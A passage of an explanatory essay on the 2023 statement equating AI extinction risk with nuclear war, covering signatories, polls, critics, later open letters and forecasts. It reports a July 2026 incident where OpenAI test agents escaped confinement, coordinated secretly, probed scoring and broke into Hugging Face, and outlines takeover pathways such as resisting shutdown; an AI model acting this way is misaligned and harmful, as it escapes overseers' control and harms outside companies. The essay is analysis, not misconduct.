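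Hinton and Bengio, whom the press release describes as the two most cited computer scientists, head the list of signatories. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. Three company heads follow: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic. The Center lists each signatory under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", with Hassabis and Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed. So did Stuart Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

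Several signatories worked in China. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan were at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Jianyi Zhang at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Hendrycks said he was excited to see names from around the world because reducing the danger would take global coordination. These four were all academics, however, and the press release mentions professors from Chinese universities but no Chinese AI company. Altman and Amodei therefore could not tell from the list whether the Chinese firms they were competing with shared their fears.

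A smaller group of signatories had worked on nuclear policy or the effects of nuclear war. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore ran a Washington centre on strategic weapons. Alan Robock of Rutgers University is a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. They are well placed to judge which risks belong beside nuclear war on a list of priorities, and they agreed that AI belongs there. Their careers give them no special knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone, so their signatures add little to the case that it could.

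Other signatories included the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the singer Grimes. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, explained in an email to the Associated Press why he had signed. He wrote that the world had ignored early warnings about the climate 35 years before, and that it seemed smart to think through the problem of AI "before it's all a done deal".

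The best-known absentee was LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The Center noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The Decoder also noticed the absence of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just asked the US Senate for more regulation, but reported no explanation from him or LeCun. People may have had different reasons for not signing. Musk did not sign either, according to Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, although he had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons since 2014. Two co-founders of his AI company, xAI, are on the list.

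### Governments and the public

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and the White House press secretary responded politely, but neither announced a policy in reply. Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. The press secretary said that the country had to reduce the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities.

It is hard to tell how much the statement changed, because governments were already paying attention to AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May to discuss regulation. G7 leaders had agreed that month on the need to discuss AI rules, and the European Union was well advanced with its AI Act. DW reported that the Center released the statement to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden. Krueger thinks the statement failed. He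 wrote in a commentary for Fortune (2026) that the world had not listened in 2023 and that he wished it had. He now wants governments to control or eliminate the advanced chips that AI depends on.

The public was more receptive, at least to the wording. On 2 and 3 June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the statement to American adults on Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, and kept the answers of 2,407 people who passed its attention checks. It estimated opinion in groups defined by age, income, party and other traits, then combined the estimates according to each group's share of the national population. It estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, the estimates were 58% in favour and 22% against. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though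 most of them still agreed.

Some people agreed with the statement without being very worried about AI. In the same poll, 68% said they worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or less. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 15%, and the most common answer was near 1%. Since more than half agreed with the statement, some of them must have thought the chance was 15% or lower. This fits the reading of "priority" as a claim about attention. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may still oppose policies that would put it into practice.

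A second poll used nearly the same words and found more support. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside risks like pandemics and nuclear war. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because this poll covered voters rather than all adults. Rethink Priorities showed everyone the full sentence, so its poll does not measure how much of the agreement came from the mention of nuclear war. To measure that, a pollster would have to show half the respondents a version that ended at "global priority".

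People who disagreed with the statement most often objected to its ranking of priorities. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published by Rethink Priorities, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample for its reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Fewer, 23%, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of these people expected it to do other harm. Smaller shares expected people to keep AI under control (8.8%), thought AI was not a threat yet (7.9%), or thought it was not sophisticated or autonomous enough to do damage (5%).

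### What the critics objected to

Critics in the press and in the AI field made a similar complaint, but about AI's present harms rather than climate change. They feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from biased systems and false news before the 2024 American election. Some suspected that Altman and other executives wanted this to happen. In a tweet quoted in PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, one critic called the list a "wall of shame" and asked people to worry about what companies were already doing. *Existential Risk?*, a letter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for several of the signatories but called for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

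Hendrycks answered that society could manage urgent harms while also preparing for catastrophes, and in the press release the Center called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. He is right that a government doesn't have to choose between a law on biased hiring software and research on extinction. But officials and newspapers have limited time, and the signatories had asked them to make extinction risk a priority, so they could hardly claim that no other issue would get less attention. The critics, though, offered suspicion more than evidence that the statement in fact took attention from present harms.

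Critics aimed the charge of self-interest at the executives. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Pixel Envy called the statement self-serving and accused Altman of resisting rules that he and his peers had not helped to write. Critics could point to his conduct that month. He told the Senate that AI needed regulation, then said OpenAI would leave the European Union if the EU's rules went too far, and withdrew the threat two days later. He also favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models. A big company can bear the cost of a licence more easily than a new competitor can.

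This explains some signatures better than others. Most professors on the list had no AI model to sell, and Hinton had given up a job at Google. The firms whose leaders didn't sign had commercial motives too. Meta was releasing models for other people to download and build on, and strict rules to prevent extinction would threaten that business. The statement also asked for no licence or any other rule, so it was a poor way to obtain one. It could still have made later rules easier to introduce, so an outsider can learn less from the executives' support than from Hinton's, but the executives' motives cannot settle whether the danger is real.

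Critics also objected that the statement contained no request. DW pointed out that it didn't specify what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Martin Peers of the technology site The Information, quoted by Pixel Envy, thought scientists should apply their skills to a solution rather than to a sentence "meant to freak everyone out". Hendrycks had already said that a list of remedies would have split the coalition. Some signatories had published remedies elsewhere, and a week before the statement Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the IAEA. But because the statement contained no request, a politician could endorse it and do nothing. Sunak's reply committed him only to looking at the issue.

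Many of the signatories were building the technology they warned about. Roose remarked that the executives were racing to develop a technology they said posed grave risks. Gizmodo described them as begging the world for protection from their own work. Hinton had already given the usual defence when he explained to CNN why he had not signed a March petition to stop AI work. He said that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. Frisch and Peierls reasoned in much the same way about Germany in 1940. This argument can explain why a worried person keeps working, but it also gives that person a strong reason to seek an agreement with the rival, and the statement did not ask for one.

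### Three other open letters

Three open letters on the dangers of AI, one earlier and two later, made definite requests. None of them mentioned nuclear weapons.

| Text | Request | Mentions extinction? | Mentions nuclear weapons or war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No | No |
| 2023 statement, May 2023 | None, beyond making the risk a global priority | Yes | Yes |
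| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable | Yes | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development | No | No |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the pause letter. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the AI companies would not stop voluntarily. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, still quotes that phrase. More than 31,000 people had signed by the end of May 2023, but few worked at the leading AI companies, and none of those companies paused. Even Marcus, who signed, told the Senate that he took the letter "spiritually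 not literally". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) compared the two texts on the day the May statement appeared. By leaving out the request for a pause, the Center won the signatures of the company heads whom the pause letter had failed to attract.

By contrast, the superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, asked for more. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) described a coalition of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and religious leaders. Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Godfathers-of-AI-Warn-Superintelligence-Could-Trigger-Human-Extinction* (Gucia, 2026) put the initial number of signatories at more than 2,000, and a later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety put it above 50,000. The organisers kept the fear of extinction but left out the comparison with nuclear war.

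All 1,134 people who had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist also signed, although the company had stood apart from the 2023 statement. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who were among the academics who made the 2023 list look independent, had signed that statement as Berkeley professors and signed this letter as employees of Meta and Google DeepMind, respectively.

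According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter's signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also gave the reason that had been missing in 2023: each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Hinton made the same point about China, but the signatories used it to argue for preparing an agreement. This makes "Pacing the Frontier" a better answer than the 2023 statement to the charge that the builders warn about AI and keep building it, although they are still building it. Only a minority of staff signed. Andrew Trask, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the names with employee numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

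The three letters each proposed a policy, which evidently made a mention of nuclear war unnecessary. In the 2023 statement, the words "nuclear war" showed readers how seriously to take a danger that the signatories could not agree how to describe. Four texts are too few to establish a trend, and signatories still made nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, explained his signature in 2026 by likening AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

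Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was displeased that the newer letter did not say how large the danger was. He thought the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft, and he singled out its opening assurance that AI could make the world dramatically better, though "that outcome is not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

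## Is the danger of the same size?

The estimates that Soares complained about cover only AI. Comparing AI with nuclear war also requires estimating the danger of an all-out nuclear war, which has never happened, and deciding which outcome to count. A war that killed two billion people would be the worst event in history, but about three-quarters of humanity would survive it.

### From warheads to famine

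Nuclear explosions alone could hardly kill everyone. If each of the world's 12,187 warheads killed 166,000 people, the highest estimate for Hiroshima, the total would be about two billion. This estimate is crude because most modern warheads are much more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, but many are in storage, and planners would aim many others at missile silos or airfields rather than cities. Still, it shows why the argument about extinction is mostly about people who live far from any target.

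Nuclear winter is the main way a nuclear war could harm people far from the explosions. A nuclear explosion starts fires over a wide area, and in a dense city they can merge into a firestorm that drives smoke high into the atmosphere. Rain cannot wash out soot that has risen above the clouds, so it spreads around the globe and dims the sun for years. The cooling ruins harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* discusses a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, who found that hunger would kill more people than the weapons themselves. They estimated more than five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

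The severity of a nuclear winter depends heavily on how much there is to burn at each target and how high the smoke rises. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, came to appreciate this while working on a 2025 report for the US National Academies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026). The report, the Academies' first comprehensive study of the subject since 1985, left out radioactive fallout. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

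Some specialists think a nuclear war could drive humans extinct. Brian Toon and Alan Robock, who signed the 2023 statement, compare that possibility with the extinction of the dinosaurs in their book *Earth in Flames* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) predicted that nuclear winter "would destroy civilization beyond repair within months or years". That is a weaker claim than a prediction of extinction, since people lived for a very long time without civilisation.

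Many analysts doubt that even a full nuclear exchange would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* collects reasons given by forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest. Most of the warheads would fall in the Northern Hemisphere, and some people live in the Arctic tundra or on isolated Pacific islands that nobody would have reason to attack. Some forecasters doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter, while others thought a war between India and Pakistan might be enough. A few suspected the scientists who predict nuclear winter of exaggerating to promote arms control, though one team admitted that frightening results might equally have led the scientists to campaign.

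Survivors could also adapt. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* argues that physics and current technology would allow humanity to grow enough food, using seaweed, greenhouses and relocated crops, and that trade and distribution would be the harder problems. A war and famine that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. So nuclear war could plausibly kill billions, but it could kill everyone only if the most pessimistic assumptions about soot held and almost every attempt to adapt failed.

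### From present models to extinction

There is no equivalent calculation for AI, because nothing about a model corresponds to the number of people a warhead can kill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that people usually describe extinction from AI in vague terms, without the concrete steps by which today's systems could become catastrophic. For the usual story about loss of control to happen, AI systems would have to act on their own for long periods and do things their developers had not authorised. They would have to become much more capable than people and prevent anyone from shutting them down. They would also need the means to kill billions of people and some reason to do it.

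The first two of these have already happened. Companies now use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to research markets and negotiate contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The clearest case of unauthorised action came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Hundreds of the agents worked together to reach the open internet and broke into Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports.

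In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The incident shows that agents can escape confinement, cooperate without being told to and attack a real company before their developers notice. It doesn't show that they wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. OpenAI had given them a hacking test, which called for some of this behaviour but not for an attack on that company. OpenAI also contained the agents once it understood what had happened.

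The later steps are inferences, because nobody has built a superintelligence and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. There is some evidence about the means of killing. The Los Angeles Times notes that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses, and Hinton lists viruses and cyberattacks among the ways AI could destroy humanity. But somebody or something would still have to make and spread a virus, and people would try to stop the outbreak.

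People on remote islands might survive an AI disaster, as they might a nuclear war. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that it might make the earth uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project, for instance by cooling it. A nuclear war ends when the weapons are used up or the commanders stop, but a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for survivors. This is the best reason to think that an AI disaster is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction, though it assumes capabilities that nobody has yet observed.

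### Two sets of estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used his own judgement to estimate a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by about 2120 and a 0.1% chance from nuclear war. AI is a hundred times as dangerous by these estimates. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and outcomes in which people survive without any prospect of recovery.

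The tournament had many more participants. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, presents them alongside the forecasts for other dangers. The table gives median forecasts for 2100, with Ord's figures for comparison. In the table, "specialists" means AI experts for AI and nuclear experts for nuclear weapons.

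| Forecast | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe, specialists | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Extinction, specialists | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but thought AI five times as likely to cause extinction. The order reverses because they thought an AI catastrophe much more likely to end in extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives 1.9% for nuclear weapons, or roughly one catastrophe in fifty, and 18% for AI, or more than one in six. These ratios only approximate what any one forecaster believed, but they fit the arguments about survivors.

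The ranking also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at 0.001% and from AI at 0.0001%. AI became the larger risk only in their forecasts for 2050. The same forecasts could therefore support opposite priorities, depending on whether someone cares mainly about the next few years or about the whole century.

Ord and the superforecasters agree that AI is a greater threat to human survival than nuclear war, but not on how much greater. The superforecasters' ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is about five, while Ord's is about 100. These figures don't support Hadshar's summary, which calls the superforecasters' extinction risk from AI "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the nuclear one and says that Ord agrees with them on the ratios.

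The superforecasters' ratios are more reliable than the specialists', because the same 88 people answered both sets of questions. Among the specialists, about 30 AI experts gave the AI forecasts and 13 nuclear experts gave the nuclear ones. People often enter a field because they already think its subject is dangerous. Many of the tournament's experts also came from the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about extinction more than most people do.

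Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%. People who are good at predicting others' opinions may also be better at forecasting events, but the evidence for this comes from questions about the near future.

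### What later surveys add

Both sets of estimates predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the closest thing to an update. It reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey used the same definition of catastrophe, but respondents gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

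The institute didn't ask about nuclear war or extinction separately, so nobody can recalculate the 2022 ratios from this survey. But with rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of catastrophe to AI, which makes AI about twice as dangerous as everything else combined, including nuclear war. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. The categories overlap, however, because a nuclear war started by an AI would belong in both. The 10% for rapid progress is also no higher than the 12% that the 2022 specialists gave without assuming rapid progress, though the panels differed.

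A separate survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% to 60% to a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and researchers who choose to answer a survey may also be unrepresentative, though to a lesser degree.

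The revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Metaculus, a public forecasting website. As of March 2026, its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Nuclear war and all other causes account for the remaining two or so, so these users also consider AI a bigger threat to human survival than nuclear war.

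Not everyone accepts that ranking. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that LeCun thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from other well-known figures, including 10% to 25% from Amodei and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many of these estimates give no date and use different definitions of "doom".

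The definition of "catastrophe" also varies between studies. The tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million deaths. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey of nuclear experts, set the threshold at 10 million. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers that required only one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. Because the thresholds differ so much, comparing this result with the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons does not show that AI is more dangerous.

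In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to health and warned that they could end humanity by 2100, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both remains low. "Malicious use" covers people who use AI as a weapon, whereas Hubinger and most of the AI researchers who speak of extinction worry mainly about losing control of it. The following month, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone could hold that opinion about policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

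### The 36% survey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people working on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey asked whether they agreed that it was "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could lead in this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. News reports have claimed that 36% of AI researchers expect such a catastrophe, but the survey asked only whether it was plausible.

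Calling something plausible is much weaker than expecting it, so a researcher who put the chance at 2% could reasonably have agreed with the survey statement. The statement also doesn't mention extinction or say how bad an all-out nuclear war would be, so respondents had to judge the war's severity for themselves. They could not choose a neutral answer, and the instructions told people with even a slight preference to pick a side.

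The sample was small and uneven. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. Michael and colleagues counted the 327 who had written at least two recent papers in the field, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

The figure may still understate how many were seriously worried, because some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and the use of every system. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree than respondents overall. Even before ChatGPT, a sizeable minority of these researchers considered an AI disaster on this scale plausible.

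### Harm that has happened and harm that has not

Critics of the comparison can point out that nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while no AI system has caused comparable destruction. They can also argue that any estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI lacks a proper basis, because there are no similar events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

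The spread of answers supports the critics. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts into annual risks. Several forecasts for AI were exactly zero. The lowest of the rest comes to about one in eight trillion a year, while the specialists' median of 3% by 2100 comes to about one in 2,600. The forecasters were informed and had argued with one another for months, yet their answers still differed by a factor of three billion, so the answers cannot all be measurements of the same thing.

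Nuclear forecasts have a better basis, but a weaker one than Hiroshima suggests. The bombings of 1945 killed far less than 10% of humanity, so most forecasters in the tournament put the number of past nuclear catastrophes at zero. Some then used the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in *n* years and its annual probability is constant, that probability is below 3/*n* with roughly 95% confidence. For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, the limit is 3.9% a year. An annual risk that high would mean about a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2100, so the limit excludes almost nothing. No amount of experience could give a frequency for human extinction, since it can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, finds the same deep uncertainty for every possible cause of extinction.

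The usual reply is that the bomb was undemonstrated too. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion until the Trinity test in July 1945, and anyone who insisted on seeing one before taking the danger seriously would have been wrong. This is a good answer to the demand for a demonstration, but it doesn't support any particular probability. The dangers people feared from gene-splicing in the 1970s were undemonstrated as well, and they turned out to be exaggerated. The physicists also had far more evidence to work from. By 1939 they had measured the neutrons that make a chain reaction possible. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recalls that before Trinity, Bethe could calculate that the explosion would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no calculation that predicts what a superintelligence would do.

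The Hugging Face break-in weakens the critics' case in one respect. Before July 2026, a sceptic could say that AI agents escaping from their developers and attacking outsiders was only a story. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* now treats autonomous attacks as something that has already happened. But the incident is weaker evidence than Hiroshima, which showed the bomb doing what people feared. It also differs from the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, when a false alarm could have led to a launch order and everyone knew what the missiles would do. The tournament's forecasters still had to guess how likely each near miss was to end in war, but estimating the risk of extinction from the Hugging Face incident means guessing at several steps that nobody has seen.

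The incident supports the defenders' reply less than it might seem to. The neutron measurements of 1939 mattered because physicists could combine them with a theory to work out what a bomb would need. No such theory connects a break-in at a software company with human extinction. People can reasonably raise their estimate of the danger after July, especially if they had assumed that developers would notice their agents misbehaving, but they can't tell from the incident how far to raise it. The institute's 2026 survey closed a month earlier, so its forecasts don't reflect the news.

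A deadlier demonstration may be coming. In that survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. An event that just met this threshold would kill fewer people than many air crashes, or nobody if the damage were only financial. It would show that AI can cause a disaster, but it would not settle whether AI could cause extinction.

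### A slow cascade instead of a strike

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think the comparison uses the wrong part of nuclear history. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, they object to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They trace this focus on sudden effects to the early Cold War, before scientists understood that the indirect effects of a nuclear war might be worse. They think nuclear winter is a better model for AI, in which damage spreads through global systems in ways that are complex and hard to predict. They see such a cascade already beginning, as disinformation undermines trust and social media algorithms increase polarisation. They also fear that people who imagine AI as a single explosion will repeat the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

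The forecasters' expectations partly fit this picture. When the institute asked in 2026 how a major AI disaster would happen, the most common answers were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Both do much of their harm indirectly, as when a failed power grid shuts down hospitals and water supplies. The nuclear winter comparison doesn't imply a smaller danger either, since Xia and colleagues expected famine to kill more people than the weapons would.

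The comparison with nuclear winter works less well for the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack emphasise. Climate scientists disagree about the amount of soot, but they can simulate how it blocks sunlight and how crops respond. No one has a comparable model of how polarisation would lead to mass death. A nuclear winter also has a definite starting point. If no one launches the weapons, the fires never start and the harvests don't fail. Disinformation and the gradual transfer of decisions to machines have no such starting point, so a government trying to prevent that kind of cascade would have to decide which of many small and often useful steps to stop.

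## Runaway processes: chain reactions and self-improving AI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked whether a machine could behave like an atomic pile (an early term for a nuclear reactor) above its critical size. He was answering an objection he traced to the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. If she was right, a machine would respond to an idea and then fall quiet, as a small pile does after a stray neutron enters it. In a large enough pile, the disturbance from one neutron can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few minds build a whole theory out of it, and he asked whether anyone could make a machine that did the same.

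Turing was thinking about ideas multiplying inside one mind, while the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on wartime codes, described machines that design other machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this purely as a warning.

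Eliezer Yudkowsky connected the nuclear chain reaction to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a 2008 essay he retold the story of the first reactor, Enrico Fermi's Chicago pile, and stressed how small a change separates a reaction that dies down from one that keeps growing. He later began a long paper on self-improving AI with Good's argument, but he treated the strength of the feedback as an open problem. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to Fermi's experiment and draws a lesson about safety from it.

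### The arithmetic of the pile

The behaviour of a pile depends on its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If *N*₀ fissions start the process, the *n*th generation after them has *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ fissions.

When *k* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and all the generations together add up to *N*₀/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9, a single fission leads to an average of 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, making ten in all. With *k* = 0.99 the total is 100, and with *k* = 0.999 it is 1,000. Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers of uranium and graphite, and used this steep rise to work out in advance which layer would make the pile critical.

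When *k* is above 1, the total has no limit until something changes *k*. On its first critical run the Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, so each generation of fissions was 0.06% larger than the one before, and doubling took just over 1,155 generations. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. Dividing two minutes by 1,155 gives an average generation time of about a tenth of a second.

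Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave the nucleus at the moment it splits, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them had done so, the reaction rate would have doubled roughly once a second. But about 0.65% of neutrons come from the fragments of the split nucleus, which release them seconds later on average. With the multiplication factor *k* at 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone contributed only 0.994, so the reaction could not grow without the delayed ones. The delay gave people time to push the control rods back in.

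Fermi knew about this margin. If he had raised *k* by roughly another 0.65%, prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the growth, too quickly for anyone to stop it by hand. The pile could have melted or caught fire under the stands of a university stadium, with no containment building around it, though it could not have exploded like an atomic bomb, which needs far purer fissile material. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that Fermi's team avoided disaster because they understood the process, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have added little if nobody had understood it. It also concedes that Fermi could have been wrong.

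### A similar threshold for AI research

The usual model of AI research feedback, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used in a 2025 report, tracks growth in software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute. The model assumes that AI does all the research and that the supply of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

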